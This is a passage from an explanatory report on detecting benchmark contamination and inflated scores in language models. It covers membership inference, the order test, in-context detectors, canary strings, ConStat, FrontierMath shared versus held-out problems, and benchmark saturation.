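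Duan and colleagues found two main reasons for these poor results. Developers train large models on enormous collections and usually show them each text only about once, so each text has little effect on the model's probabilities. Seen and unseen texts also share many phrases. When the researchers changed a few tokens in training texts, the methods classified the edited texts as unseen, often more confidently than they did texts that really were unseen. Probability tests can therefore miss reworded questions, as n-gram searches do.

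#### Date differences in earlier studies

Earlier studies had reported much better results, with AUCs around 0.8. Many of them compared training texts with texts written after the model's training data ended. Later texts mention new events and use new phrases, so a model can assign them low probabilities because of these differences rather than because they were absent from its training data. Duan and colleagues concluded that this difference probably explained the high scores Shi and colleagues had reported for Min-K% Prob.

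Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, avoided date differences by choosing training texts at random. They also used a much stronger method, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA). The attacker trains many reference models on random halves of the same collection, so each text is in the training data of about half the models. The attacker then checks whether the target model's loss on a text looks more like the losses of the models trained on it or of those that were not.

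With 128 reference models, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 for target models trained once on a standard amount of data. Repeating the training data made detection easier. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Benchmark questions that appear on many websites may therefore be easier to detect than ordinary text. But few auditors could afford to train 128 copies of a commercial model, even if they had its training data.

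#### Pooling many questions

Combining weak evidence about single questions can produce strong evidence about a whole benchmark. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) that membership inference works on language models, but only when the auditor combines evidence from many documents.

If a method has an AUC of 0.55 and its scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, the average scores of leaked and unseen questions differ by only 0.18 standard deviations. With 1,000 independent questions of each kind, that difference is about four standard errors, which is convincing. With 198 of each, the number of questions in GPQA Diamond, it is only 1.8 standard errors. The unseen questions must also come from the same source and period as the suspect ones, because otherwise date differences could explain the gap in scores.

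### The order test

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a way to test for leaks without a set of unseen questions. The order of questions in a benchmark is often arbitrary, but a model that trained on the published file may remember which question follows which. The simplest version of their test has four steps:

1. Join the questions in their published order and record the log-probability that the model assigns to the whole text.
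2. Shuffle the questions m times and record the log-probability of each shuffled text.
3. Count the shuffles that the model finds more probable than the published order, and call this number b.
4. Calculate p = (b + 1)/(m + 1). A small p is evidence of a leak.

A benchmark with three questions, A, B and C, shows why the test limits false positives. A model that was not trained on the file may still assign the highest probability to one of the six possible orders, such as BCA, because one question happens to lead naturally into another. But if the published order was chosen at random, it has only a one-in-six chance of being the order the model rates most probable.

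The same reasoning applies to a longer benchmark. Suppose the published order has a log-probability of −410 and the best of 19 shuffles has −415. No shuffle scores as high as the published order, so b = 0 and p = 1/20 = 0.05. For a model with no exposure to the file, the published order is one of 20 random orders, so it has a 5% chance of ranking first. An auditor who reports a leak only when p is 0.05 or less will wrongly report one for a clean model at most 5% of the time. This limit holds for any model because the randomness comes from the order of the benchmark's items.

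With m shuffles, p cannot fall below 1/(m + 1), so strong evidence requires many shuffles and a lot of computation. Oren and colleagues developed a faster version that splits the benchmark into groups of adjacent questions, called shards. For each shard, the auditor subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. The auditor then uses a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

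If four shards had differences of 2, 1, 3 and 2, the average would be 2 with a standard error of 0.41, giving p ≈ 0.008. Four shards are too few for a reliable test; Oren and colleagues used 50. The guarantee for this version is approximate and assumes the questions are independent.

#### How well the order test works

To find out how large a leak the test could detect, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. They detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data, with p-values of 2 in 100 billion or less, but none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

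They then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of leaks. The clearest exception was Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, with p = 0.001. This is weaker evidence than the same result from a single test, because a low p-value is more likely to occur by chance across about 30 tests.

The guarantee fails if the published order isn't random. A file may number its questions, sort them by topic or place near-duplicates together, and a model that never trained on the file could then assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues suspected this problem in at least 14 of MMLU's subject files. They recommend that benchmark authors shuffle their questions and say that they did.

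This condition matters for *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which applied the test to multilingual benchmarks. It reported leaks at the 0.001 significance level for instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral, including on the reading test XQuAD. XQuAD asks several questions about each passage, and the published order keeps those questions together, so even a model that was never trained on XQuAD could assign a higher probability to that order. However, the base version of Gemma showed no sign of contamination, which is some evidence against that explanation.

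A developer can also hide a leak from the test, deliberately or not, by shuffling or rewording the questions before training. The auditor also needs the model's probabilities for text the auditor supplies, which many commercial services no longer provide.

### The in-context-learning detector

Another approach relies on how a model responds to examples. A few examples from an unfamiliar dataset usually help a model predict the next one. If the model already knows the dataset, they add little and can disrupt its memory of the text. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, turned this into a detector called CoDeC, which also needs token probabilities:

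1. Record the average log-probability of each text in the dataset.
2. Put one or more other texts from the same dataset in front of it, and record the average again.
3. Calculate the share of texts whose log-probability fell.

If the added examples lower the log-probability of 85 out of 100 texts, the CoDeC score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. It separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.785 for Min-K% Prob. These figures are for ranking whole datasets, which is easier than classifying single texts. The unseen datasets were also newer than the training data, which may have made the two groups easier to separate.

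A second experiment avoided this problem. Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned four models on particular datasets, and the detector's score for each dataset rose above 90%, which shows that the detector responds to training.

Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data. Fine-tuning on part of MMLU also raised the score for MMLU questions the model had not seen. In OLMo 7B, scores for the training datasets had already risen sharply after only about 2% of training. The score must therefore largely reflect familiarity with a type of text. Zawalski and colleagues also warn that a score near 50% does not indicate a leak if the dataset is very diverse.

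### Completion and guessing probes

When a service returns only text, an auditor can give the model the opening words of a test question and ask it to continue. Oren and colleagues describe one version in which GPT-4 rates how closely the continuation matches the original. OpenAI used a more elaborate version when it questioned models about SWE-bench fixes. If a model reproduces a long, unpredictable passage exactly, that is strong evidence that it was trained on the passage. But a model may complete a predictable sentence it has never seen, and it can benefit from a leaked question even if it can't recite it.

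Guessing probes test whether a model can reproduce details of a test item that knowledge of the subject would not supply. In TS-Guessing, the auditor hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. Many wrong options are possible, so reproducing the original one suggests that the model memorized the question. The auditor can also shuffle the options and check whether the model still gives the letter that was correct in the original order.

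In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) tested whether this probe would detect a translated leak. They fine-tuned four small models on English practice questions plus different amounts of MMLU's test questions in Arabic, then tested the models in English. The table compares models trained on none of the Arabic test questions with models trained on all of them.

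| Model | English MMLU score without the test questions | With all test questions in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |

The guessing probe gave a clear signal only for Llama, which returned the original letter 64.5% of the time after training on half the Arabic questions, against 25% expected by chance. Min-K%++, a later version of Min-K% Prob, had AUCs of 0.33 to 0.44 on MMLU, so it did not detect the leak in any model. Some of the score gain may have come from extra practice with the question format, because the models in the first column trained on fewer questions. Gemma, for example, started below the 25% expected from guessing.

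Abbas and colleagues also checked how often a model gave the same answer in English, Arabic and French. Training Qwen on half the Arabic questions raised its agreement from 9.0% to 79.9%, but even training it on all of them raised its score by less than three points. Mistral's score rose most, but its agreement changed little. Agreement between languages can therefore suggest that a model has seen the test questions, but it is a poor guide to how much its score has risen.

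### Uncovering the Tells

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, adapted the in-context-learning detector for services that return only text. They ask the model for one token at a time and check whether it matches the real text:

1. Choose up to 16 positions in a document.
2. At each position, give the model the real text up to that point and ask for the next token.
3. Ask again with excerpts from three similar documents in the same dataset placed in front.
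4. Keep the positions where the excerpts changed a right prediction to a wrong one, or the reverse.
5. Calculate the share of these changes that made the prediction wrong.

In one patent that the model had trained on, the excerpts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, for a score of 11/13, or 85%. In a newer patent, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1, for a score of 1/11, or 9%.

The excerpts change the prediction at only about 10% of positions, so choosing positions at random wastes most of the queries. Lau and colleagues instead choose positions where the preceding words also appear in the excerpts, starting with the longest matches. This method achieved similar accuracy to random choice with about a third as many queries. Testing 100 documents takes at most 3,200 queries.

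They tested the method on 11 open models with known training data, and separately on models that they had fine-tuned on randomly chosen datasets. Because those datasets were chosen at random, differences in date or subject between seen and unseen datasets can't explain the results for the fine-tuned models. The last two columns of the table are for the 11 open models, with thresholds set to flag about 5% of unseen datasets.

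| Method | Access | AUC, original models | AUC, random exposure | Seen datasets detected | Unseen datasets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | Text only | 0.952 | 0.858 | 116 of 129 | 9 of 179 |
| Completion probe | Text only | 0.732 | 0.757 | 51 of 129 | 8 of 168 |
| CoDeC | Probabilities | 0.961 | 0.951 | 110 of 129 | 9 of 179 |
| Loss | Probabilities | 0.585 | 0.849 | 21 of 129 | 11 of 179 |
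| Min-K% Prob | Probabilities | 0.599 | 0.879 | 16 of 129 | 10 of 179 |
| Loss adjusted for compressibility (zlib) | Probabilities | 0.759 | 0.550 | 26 of 129 | 9 of 179 |

The new method works well with text-only access, but some of its success on the original models may come from differences between the datasets. A simple classifier separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.718 using only the documents, without any model outputs. The zlib method fell almost to chance when exposure was random, so its earlier advantage probably came from these dataset differences.

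Another experiment tested this directly with GSM8K and MBPP, two benchmarks that a text classifier can tell apart perfectly. Lau and colleagues found that their method could not separate the two when a model had trained on neither or both, but reached an AUC of about 0.95 when it had trained on only one. This is good evidence that the method responds to exposure itself. Under random exposure, though, counting how often the model predicted the next token correctly worked better than their method, with AUCs of up to 0.935. The datasets were unusually easy to detect because the models had just trained directly on them.

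#### Audits of commercial models

Lau and colleagues then tested five commercial models but could not reach reliable conclusions about any of them. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, and gave the right token at only about 1% of positions. Opus received the maximum score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, but that score came from three changed predictions in one document.

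DeepSeek V3 scored 0.42 on Wikipedia text, which it had almost certainly trained on, and 0.52 on the 2026 AIME competition, which took place after its release. The method clearly failed to separate seen from unseen text, though the uncertainty intervals overlap, so the result isn't evidence that it works backwards. Strong models already predict familiar text well, which leaves few predictions for the excerpts to change. The method also requires users to supply the beginning of a model's reply, which some companies no longer allow.

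### Canary strings and watermarked items

A canary string is a long random code that benchmark authors put in their files. Developers can remove any training document that contains it. Auditors can give a model the first part of the code and see whether it supplies the rest. The code is too long and random to guess, so a correct completion shows that the model trained on text containing it.

An auditor who has token probabilities may need only a weaker trace. They compare the canary's probability with that of other random codes, a method that Oren and colleagues attribute to 2019 work by Carlini and colleagues. If the canary is more probable than all of 999 alternatives, the p-value is 1/1,000. The guarantee works as in the order test, because the benchmark's creators chose the canary at random.

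Searching for a canary can still give the wrong answer about whether a file contains test questions. Someone may quote the canary in an article about the benchmark without including any questions, or copy the questions to another site without the canary. In the second case, a developer who filters out every file with the canary would still train on the copied questions.

Watermarking adds a detectable pattern to the questions themselves. For example, authors can write two equivalent versions of each question, publish one at random and keep the other secret. A model trained on neither version should prefer the published one about half the time. The probability of it preferring the published version for at least 65 of 100 questions by chance is about 0.2%. In a more automated method, a language model rewords each question while favoring words picked by a secret key.

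A watermark remains when someone copies a question, but a thorough paraphrase or translation can remove it. Benchmark developers must also check that rewording a question to add the watermark hasn't changed its meaning or difficulty. Neither method can mark copies of an old benchmark that are already online.

### Reinforcement learning and reasoning models

Later training can hide the traces these methods use while leaving the score inflated. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this on six mathematics and science benchmarks in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on half of each benchmark's questions, with solutions written by a stronger model, and kept the other half for comparison. The leak raised the average score from 38.4% to 47.2%. At this stage, the loss method detected the leak with an AUC of 0.755, and LiRA did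 so with an AUC of 0.891.

They then trained the model further with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that has a model try each problem several times and rewards correct answers. Although this training used only clean problems, it lowered the loss method's AUC to 0.613. In a longer run of 156 steps, the AUCs of both loss and Min-K% Prob fell almost to chance. The leak still inflated the model's score, which stayed 5.0 points above that of an uncontaminated model given the same reinforcement learning.

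Further ordinary fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the leak, so extra training alone cannot explain the effect. Wang, Li and colleagues traced it to clipping, which limits how far one reinforcement learning update can change a token's probability. The AUC fell by 14 points on a 100-point scale with clipping, but by only 2 points without it. Their mathematical analysis suggests that clipping makes the probabilities of the model's correct answers more similar between seen and unseen questions. Many other reinforcement learning methods use clipping, so they may hide leaks too.

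Leaks were also hard to detect in models that could already reason well. The researchers fine-tuned four such models on leaked questions and solutions as the last step of training. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%. None of the ten detection methods averaged an AUC above 0.66 on any of the four models, and most results were close to 0.5. Training had made the models more confident on the unseen half of each benchmark as well, which left little difference to detect. Similarly, scores in the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues rose as much on unseen puzzles as on seen ones.

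The detectors had to judge solutions the models wrote themselves instead of the solutions used in training, so an auditor with the original solutions might detect more. Lau and colleagues did use the original text, and found that their signal mostly persisted through later training. But their models had not gone through the long reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, so the two findings don't conflict.

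### Interpreting positive and negative results

The probability of a leak after a test result depends on the test's error rates and on how likely a leak was beforehand. Suppose 20% of the datasets an auditor checks have leaked, and the error rates match those Lau and colleagues measured on the original 11 models. After a positive result from their method, the probability of a leak rises to 82%, and after a negative result it falls to 3%. For Min-K% Prob, the figures are 36% and 19%, so a negative result barely changes the probability. The error rates on a commercial model are usually unknown, so nobody can make this calculation reliably.

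Positive results also support different claims. A low p-value in the order test is evidence that the model trained on the questions in their published order, if that order was random. A high CoDeC score supports only the broader claim that the model trained on the dataset or similar text. An n-gram match shows that the training data contained the matching words, which may not include the answer.

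None of these results shows that the leak raised the model's score, because a model can be trained on test questions and gain little from them. In Li's comparison, Llama 2 70B did no better on leaked MMLU questions than on the rest, and the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained scored higher only when their training data contained many copies of a test.

A negative result is most useful when the auditor knows how large a leak the test would have detected. Oren and colleagues could interpret their negative results because they had first planted leaks of known size. They concluded that the public models had probably not seen most of the benchmarks more than two to ten times in their original form. This does not rule out translations or paraphrases, which can raise scores but which the order test cannot detect. Other methods, such as ConStat, test for inflated performance instead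 of memorized text.

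## Detecting inflated scores with new or altered questions

Evaluators can give a model a second, similar test with new questions and check whether it does worse than it should. This requires no search for traces of a leak and no access to training data or token probabilities, and it estimates the inflation in points. The hard part is working out what the model should have scored on the second test.

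### Why a fall in the score is not enough

A model may score lower on a new test simply because the test is harder. In the hypothetical example below, evaluators write a new version of an old mathematics test. They give both versions to two models whose scores they suspect are inflated and to three reference models whose scores they have good reason to trust.

| Model (hypothetical) | Old test | New test | Fall | Fall minus the reference models' fall |
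|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | 62% | 50% | 12 points | – |
| Reference 2 | 74% | 62% | 12 points | – |
| Reference 3 | 86% | 74% | 12 points | – |
| Model A | 84% | 72% | 12 points | 0 points |
| Model B | 84% | 62% | 22 points | 10 points |

The reference models fell by just as much as Model A, so the harder test explains all of Model A's fall, even though the fall looks suspicious on its own. For Model B, the harder test leaves 10 points of the fall unexplained. Reference 2 got the same 62% as Model B on the new test, but it had scored only 74% on the old one.

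If each version had 1,000 questions, the standard error of Model B's fall would be about 1.9 points, so chance could hardly explain the extra 10 points. With 198 questions in each version, the standard error would be 4.3 points, and the evidence would be much weaker. Uncertainty about the reference models would weaken the evidence further.

Subtracting a single average drop works only if the new test's difficulty lowers every model's score by the same amount. A harder test might lower a score of 95% by only 3 points and a score of 60% by as many as 15. Evaluators then need to predict the drop separately for each level of ability.

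### ConStat

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. They call a model contaminated if it scores higher on a benchmark than its result on a similar test would predict, judging by how other models do on both. This definition covers adaptive overfitting as well as leaks, and it excludes leaks that leave the score unchanged. What the test measures is therefore better described as inflation. It works as follows:

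1. Give the original benchmark and a comparison test to a set of reference models. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 models from established developers, plus an imaginary model that guesses at random.
2. Rank the reference scores on each test and pair them by rank, so that the third-highest score on one test goes with the third-highest on the other.
3. Fit a smooth curve through the pairs.
4. Find the suspect model's comparison score on the curve and read off the predicted score on the original benchmark.
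5. Subtract the predicted score from the actual one.

In symbols, the estimated inflation is

δ = S(M) − H(S_ref(M))

where S(M) is the model's score on the original benchmark, S_ref(M) is its score on the comparison test and H is the curve. In an illustration by Dekoninck and colleagues, a model gets 60% on the comparison test. The curve predicts 37% on the original benchmark, but the model scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points.

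The estimate depends on which reference models and questions the evaluators happened to choose. To measure this uncertainty, Dekoninck and colleagues use the bootstrap. They draw new sets of models and questions at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculate δ for each set. The lower limit of the inflation, with 95% confidence, is

lower limit = 2δ − q

where q is the value that 95% of the recalculated estimates fall below. For Mistral 7B on GSM8K, Dekoninck and colleagues estimated 8.3 points of inflation with a lower limit of 4.5, which implies that q was about 12. Because the lower limit is above zero, they could reject the hypothesis that the score was not inflated.

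#### Choosing what to compare

The meaning of a gap depends on the comparison test. Dekoninck and colleagues distinguish three kinds of inflation, each of which needs different questions.

| Comparison questions | Name for the inflation | What a gap suggests | What can go undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original questions, reworded | Syntax-specific | The model memorized the wording | Training on reworded questions |
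| New questions of the same kind | Sample-specific | The model learned particular questions | Heavy practice on that kind of question |
| Another benchmark for the same ability | Benchmark-specific | The model's preparation was narrow, or the two tests differ | Preparation that helps on both benchmarks |

The method does not detect inflation from heavy practice, which is a serious gap. In the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, for example, a comparison with new puzzles would have shown no inflation, because the model improved just as much on the half of the puzzles it had not seen.

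Using a different benchmark avoids this problem but makes a gap in scores harder to interpret. Microsoft's Phi-2 appeared to have 36.4 points of inflation on GSM8K when Dekoninck and colleagues compared it with MathQA, another set of math word problems. But models could write out their reasoning on GSM8K, while on MathQA they had to choose an option immediately. They suspected that Phi-2, a small model trained to reason, had therefore lost an advantage unrelated to leaked answers.

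#### How well ConStat works

Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on benchmark questions in many different ways, which gave them 61 usable contaminated models. They trained each contaminated model on only half of a benchmark, so they could measure the real inflation by comparing the model's scores on the two halves.

With new questions of the same kind, ConStat detected 60 of the 61 models, missing one whose score was inflated by only about five points. With reworded questions, it detected 41 of the 46 models that had trained on the original wording. The best probability-based method detected 43 of the 61 and 39 of the 46, even though the researchers had tuned its threshold on questions they knew to be clean. ConStat's estimates of inflation also correlated closely with the real inflation (r² = 0.94).

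These detection rates do not measure how often ConStat would wrongly flag a clean model. The researchers also trained the models directly on one benchmark at a time, which has a stronger effect than including a few copies of the benchmark in a huge collection of web text.

They then tested public models. Using new questions of the same kind, they estimated that scores were inflated by 6.6 points for Llama 3 70B on ARC, a science test, and by about 3 points for Mistral 7B and the chat version of Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Meta had already reported contamination for the Llama 2 model on HellaSwag. None of the reference models did significantly worse than expected on reworded questions.

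The three highest-ranked 7-billion-parameter models on the Open LLM Leaderboard in May 2024 each had GSM8K scores inflated by about 9 points. Dekoninck and colleagues suggested that selection might be responsible, because the leaderboard listed thousands of models and people often used benchmark scores to tune new ones. ConStat cannot distinguish the effect of selection from that of leaked test questions.

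#### Shared exposure among reference models

The reference models may have seen the answers too. If leaked questions had raised all their scores by five points, the curve would be five points too high, and a model with eight points of inflation would appear to have three. The test would then miss inflation more often, but it would not wrongly flag more clean models.

Dekoninck and colleagues tried to limit this by testing each reference model against the others. They dropped Mistral 7B but kept the two Llama models they had flagged, so that their later tests would stay conservative. They argue that relative scores are enough for choosing between models, though not for applying a fixed capability threshold.

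GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new questions, which introduced another bias. Questions are probably easier for the model that wrote them than for other models, so Dekoninck and colleagues warn against using these questions to test GPT-4 Turbo.

### Ways to make the comparison questions

Several benchmarks from 2024 include ready-made comparison questions. Their original scores are for models that developers have since replaced, but evaluators can use the same designs to test any model.

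#### Newly written twins

For GSM1k, people wrote new grade-school mathematics problems to match those in GSM8K, so that memorized GSM8K answers would not help a model. The main problem is matching difficulty, because writers can copy a test's topics and number of steps and still produce harder questions. Dekoninck and colleagues point out that GSM1k came without a statistical test, and that slight differences between the two sets might explain part of the apparent contamination. ImageNet's replication had the same weakness.

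#### Altered numbers and names

GSM-Symbolic turns GSM8K problems into templates and fills in different names and numbers. Each new problem has the same structure as its original, so evaluators can compare them in pairs, which makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 original problems right and 870 of the altered ones. If evaluators treat the two sets as unrelated, the standard error of the 3-point drop is about 1.4 points. If they compare the problems in pairs, and the model solves only the original in 60 pairs and only the altered version in 30, the standard error is about 0.9 points.

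Small edits can still make a problem harder or impossible. Suppose a problem has someone buy 4 boxes of 6 pencils and give away 5 pencils. Changing the purchase to 17 boxes of 38 keeps the reasoning the same but makes the arithmetic harder. If the purchase is 2 boxes of 2, the person has only 4 pencils and can't give away 5. Evaluators should keep the numbers similar in size and check that every altered problem has a sensible answer.

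Templates can also produce many versions of a whole test. If a model scores higher on the original than on each of 49 altered versions, the chance of this happening by luck is one in 50, as in the order test. But this holds only if the original numbers are no easier than the replacements, and people who write word problems tend to choose convenient numbers.

A model's score may fall after such edits even without a leak, because the model may have learned only a common pattern of problem. The score may also hold steady despite a leak, since the gains from exposure in Singh's LeakScale experiment remained after rewording.

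#### Rewritten tests

MMLU-CF is a broad multiple-choice test intended as a less contaminated alternative to MMLU. It rewords questions, shuffles the options and sometimes replaces an option with "None of the other choices". These changes make memorized answers less useful, but the last one can also make a question harder. If the new option replaces the correct answer, the model has to rule out every other choice instead of recognizing the right one. A lower score on MMLU-CF than on MMLU therefore measures contamination only if evaluators correct for difficulty.

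MMLU-CF also has a public part and a private part of similar difficulty. If models begin to do better on the public part than on the private one, that suggests the public questions have leaked into their training data. This comparison is cleaner than comparing MMLU with MMLU-CF because the same people prepared both parts in the same way.

#### Tasks dated after training ended

LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems and records when each one appeared, so evaluators can compare a model's results on problems published before and after its training cutoff. LiveBench regularly adds questions, many of them based on recent material. Because both benchmarks keep adding new questions, neither depends on keeping questions secret forever.

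A sudden fall in a model's score at its training cutoff suggests that it had seen the older problems, but contests also vary in difficulty. If a model with a later cutoff also scores lower from the same date, the newer problems are probably harder. Evaluators also have to trust the developer's stated cutoff, which may not cover data added in later stages of training.

Existing work may also partly answer a new question. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before, apparently by using a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know about the preprint.

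Unsolved problems avoid this difficulty. In 2026, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems with no known solution as of August. During the test, models can use tools such as computer algebra and an offline collection of papers, but not the internet. A model whose training data ended before August cannot have learned a solution. For later models, Epoch AI can remove every problem solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. Over time, fewer problems will remain and they will probably be harder, so scores from different years will not be directly comparable.

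New questions can give good evidence of ability without showing whether older scores were inflated. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best model in the June round of First Proof solved 6 of 10 previously unseen research problems. The entrants were ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three models from academic groups, according to Scientific American. Leaked answers could not explain the six successes, but nobody had matched the ten problems to an older test, so there was no predicted score to compare with the result.

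### FrontierMath problems that OpenAI could and could not see

FrontierMath offers a rare chance to compare problems that a developer has seen with problems it has not. OpenAI commissioned and owns the original 300 problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI would receive the questions for a set of 50 problems but not the solutions. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material.

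The separation is stricter for Tier 4, the hardest group. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* states that OpenAI has the questions and solutions for 28 of the tier's 48 private problems, while Epoch AI withholds both for the other 20. Epoch AI has reported results for three generations of OpenAI models. The GPT-5 Pro row counts problems that the model solved in at least one of two runs.

| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
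|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen, the reverse of what a leak would produce. After the GPT-5.2 Pro test, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". The models could also solve very hard problems without leaked answers. GPT-5.4 Pro solved more than half of the held-out set.

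These results are weaker evidence that the shared problems gave OpenAI no advantage, because the shared and held-out problems may differ in difficulty. If the two sets were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems may well be easier, in which case the comparison could hide some inflation in scores on the shared ones.

A reference model could correct for this. Most other developers have access only to FrontierMath's 12 public problems, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. Suppose a model from one of them matched GPT-5.4 Pro's 55% on the held-out Tier 4 problems but solved only 15% of the shared ones. GPT-5.4 Pro's 25% on the shared problems would then be 10 points higher than expected, even though it is lower than its held-out score. The comparison would need a stronger model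 than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which solved only five Tier 4 problems in total.

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the shared problems, which is the direction a leak would produce. Epoch AI notes that the difference is not statistically significant, but the smaller group has only 53 problems, so the uncertainty is large. A 95% interval runs from about 4 points lower on the shared problems to 25 points higher, which is compatible with no inflation or a great deal of it. OpenAI also had the questions for all of these problems, so the comparison can detect only an advantage from having Epoch AI's solutions, not one from practicing on the questions.

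All these results come from the original version of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the June 2026 update corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If those errors were more common in one set than the other, they distorted the comparison.

The errors could also provide a more direct test for leaks. A model that memorized the answer key would repeat the key's errors, while one that solved the problems itself should rarely arrive at the same wrong answers. Epoch AI could check whether OpenAI's models matched its wrong answers more often on shared problems than on held-out ones. Unlike a score comparison, this check would not require the two sets to be equally hard, although a model could reach some wrong answers more easily than others through its own mistakes.

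### Private tests and benchmark saturation

Developers can prepare for a private test without seeing its questions. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, noted in an Epoch AI podcast that a company might happen to buy training tasks that closely resemble a hidden benchmark. Burnham recommends keeping some tests both low-profile and moderately secret, so that companies have less reason to train for them.

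*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) appears to cast doubt on private tests. The researchers examined 60 text benchmarks for saturation, which occurs when a test can no longer separate the best models, and found high or very high saturation in 29. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and the researchers advise benchmark creators not to rely on secrecy alone to keep a test useful.

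Their measure compares the highest score, s₁, with the fifth-highest, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, saturation = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. Saturation approaches 1 as that difference shrinks relative to SE. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high.

The private group contained only four benchmarks, compared with 56 public ones, so the study was unlikely to detect a benefit from privacy. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, that result would have occurred by chance about 6% of the time. The study also took one snapshot of each leaderboard, so it did not directly measure how quickly private and public tests became saturated.

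The total of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues treated the size of each test. They used the square root of the number of questions when calculating the standard error, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. A test with 10,000 questions therefore counts as if it had 100. If the top five models on that test ranged from 88% to 90%, its saturation score would be 0.82, which is high. With all 10,000 questions counted, the same two-point gap would be 4.5 standard errors wide and the saturation score would be almost zero. When they tried the full number of questions, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, although the order of the benchmarks remained similar.

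Saturation is also different from contamination. Models may all score near the top because they have mastered the task, and Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can be a sign of real progress. A private test can become saturated without any leak. Contamination can even make a benchmark look less saturated, if one model has trained on the answers and scores far above the others.

Older benchmarks in the study tended to be more saturated. Saturation was high in 42.9% of those released in the previous two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old, though the trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimize their models for familiar tests, but acknowledge that their data cannot establish the cause. Older tests may instead be easier for current models. Researchers could separate these explanations by writing new questions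 of matched difficulty for public and private benchmarks and comparing how far the scores fall.

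## Why careful evaluators get different numbers

A lower score on new questions is evidence that the original score was inflated only if the model was tested under the same conditions both times. Two evaluators rarely use the same conditions, even when they give the same model the same questions, because each has to choose a prompt, a scaffold, a host, a machine, a computing budget and a way of combining answers.

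### Prompts and temperature

GPQA Diamond supplies the questions and answer options, so evaluators only have to write the instructions and set the temperature. Epoch AI looked at four public programs that run the test and still found four different prompts, with default temperatures from 0 to 1.

Epoch AI then tried several prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and got average scores between 74% and 80%. A single score of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of 3 points, and scores varied by about this much even when Epoch AI kept the same implementation. So the experiment gives no sign that the wording mattered, though it could easily have missed a two-point effect.

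Temperature can matter more when a model works as an agent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified. They ran each model at two temperatures in each of two scaffolds, ten times per combination. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1 but 20.4% at 0. Devstral-2 did about equally well at its two temperatures.

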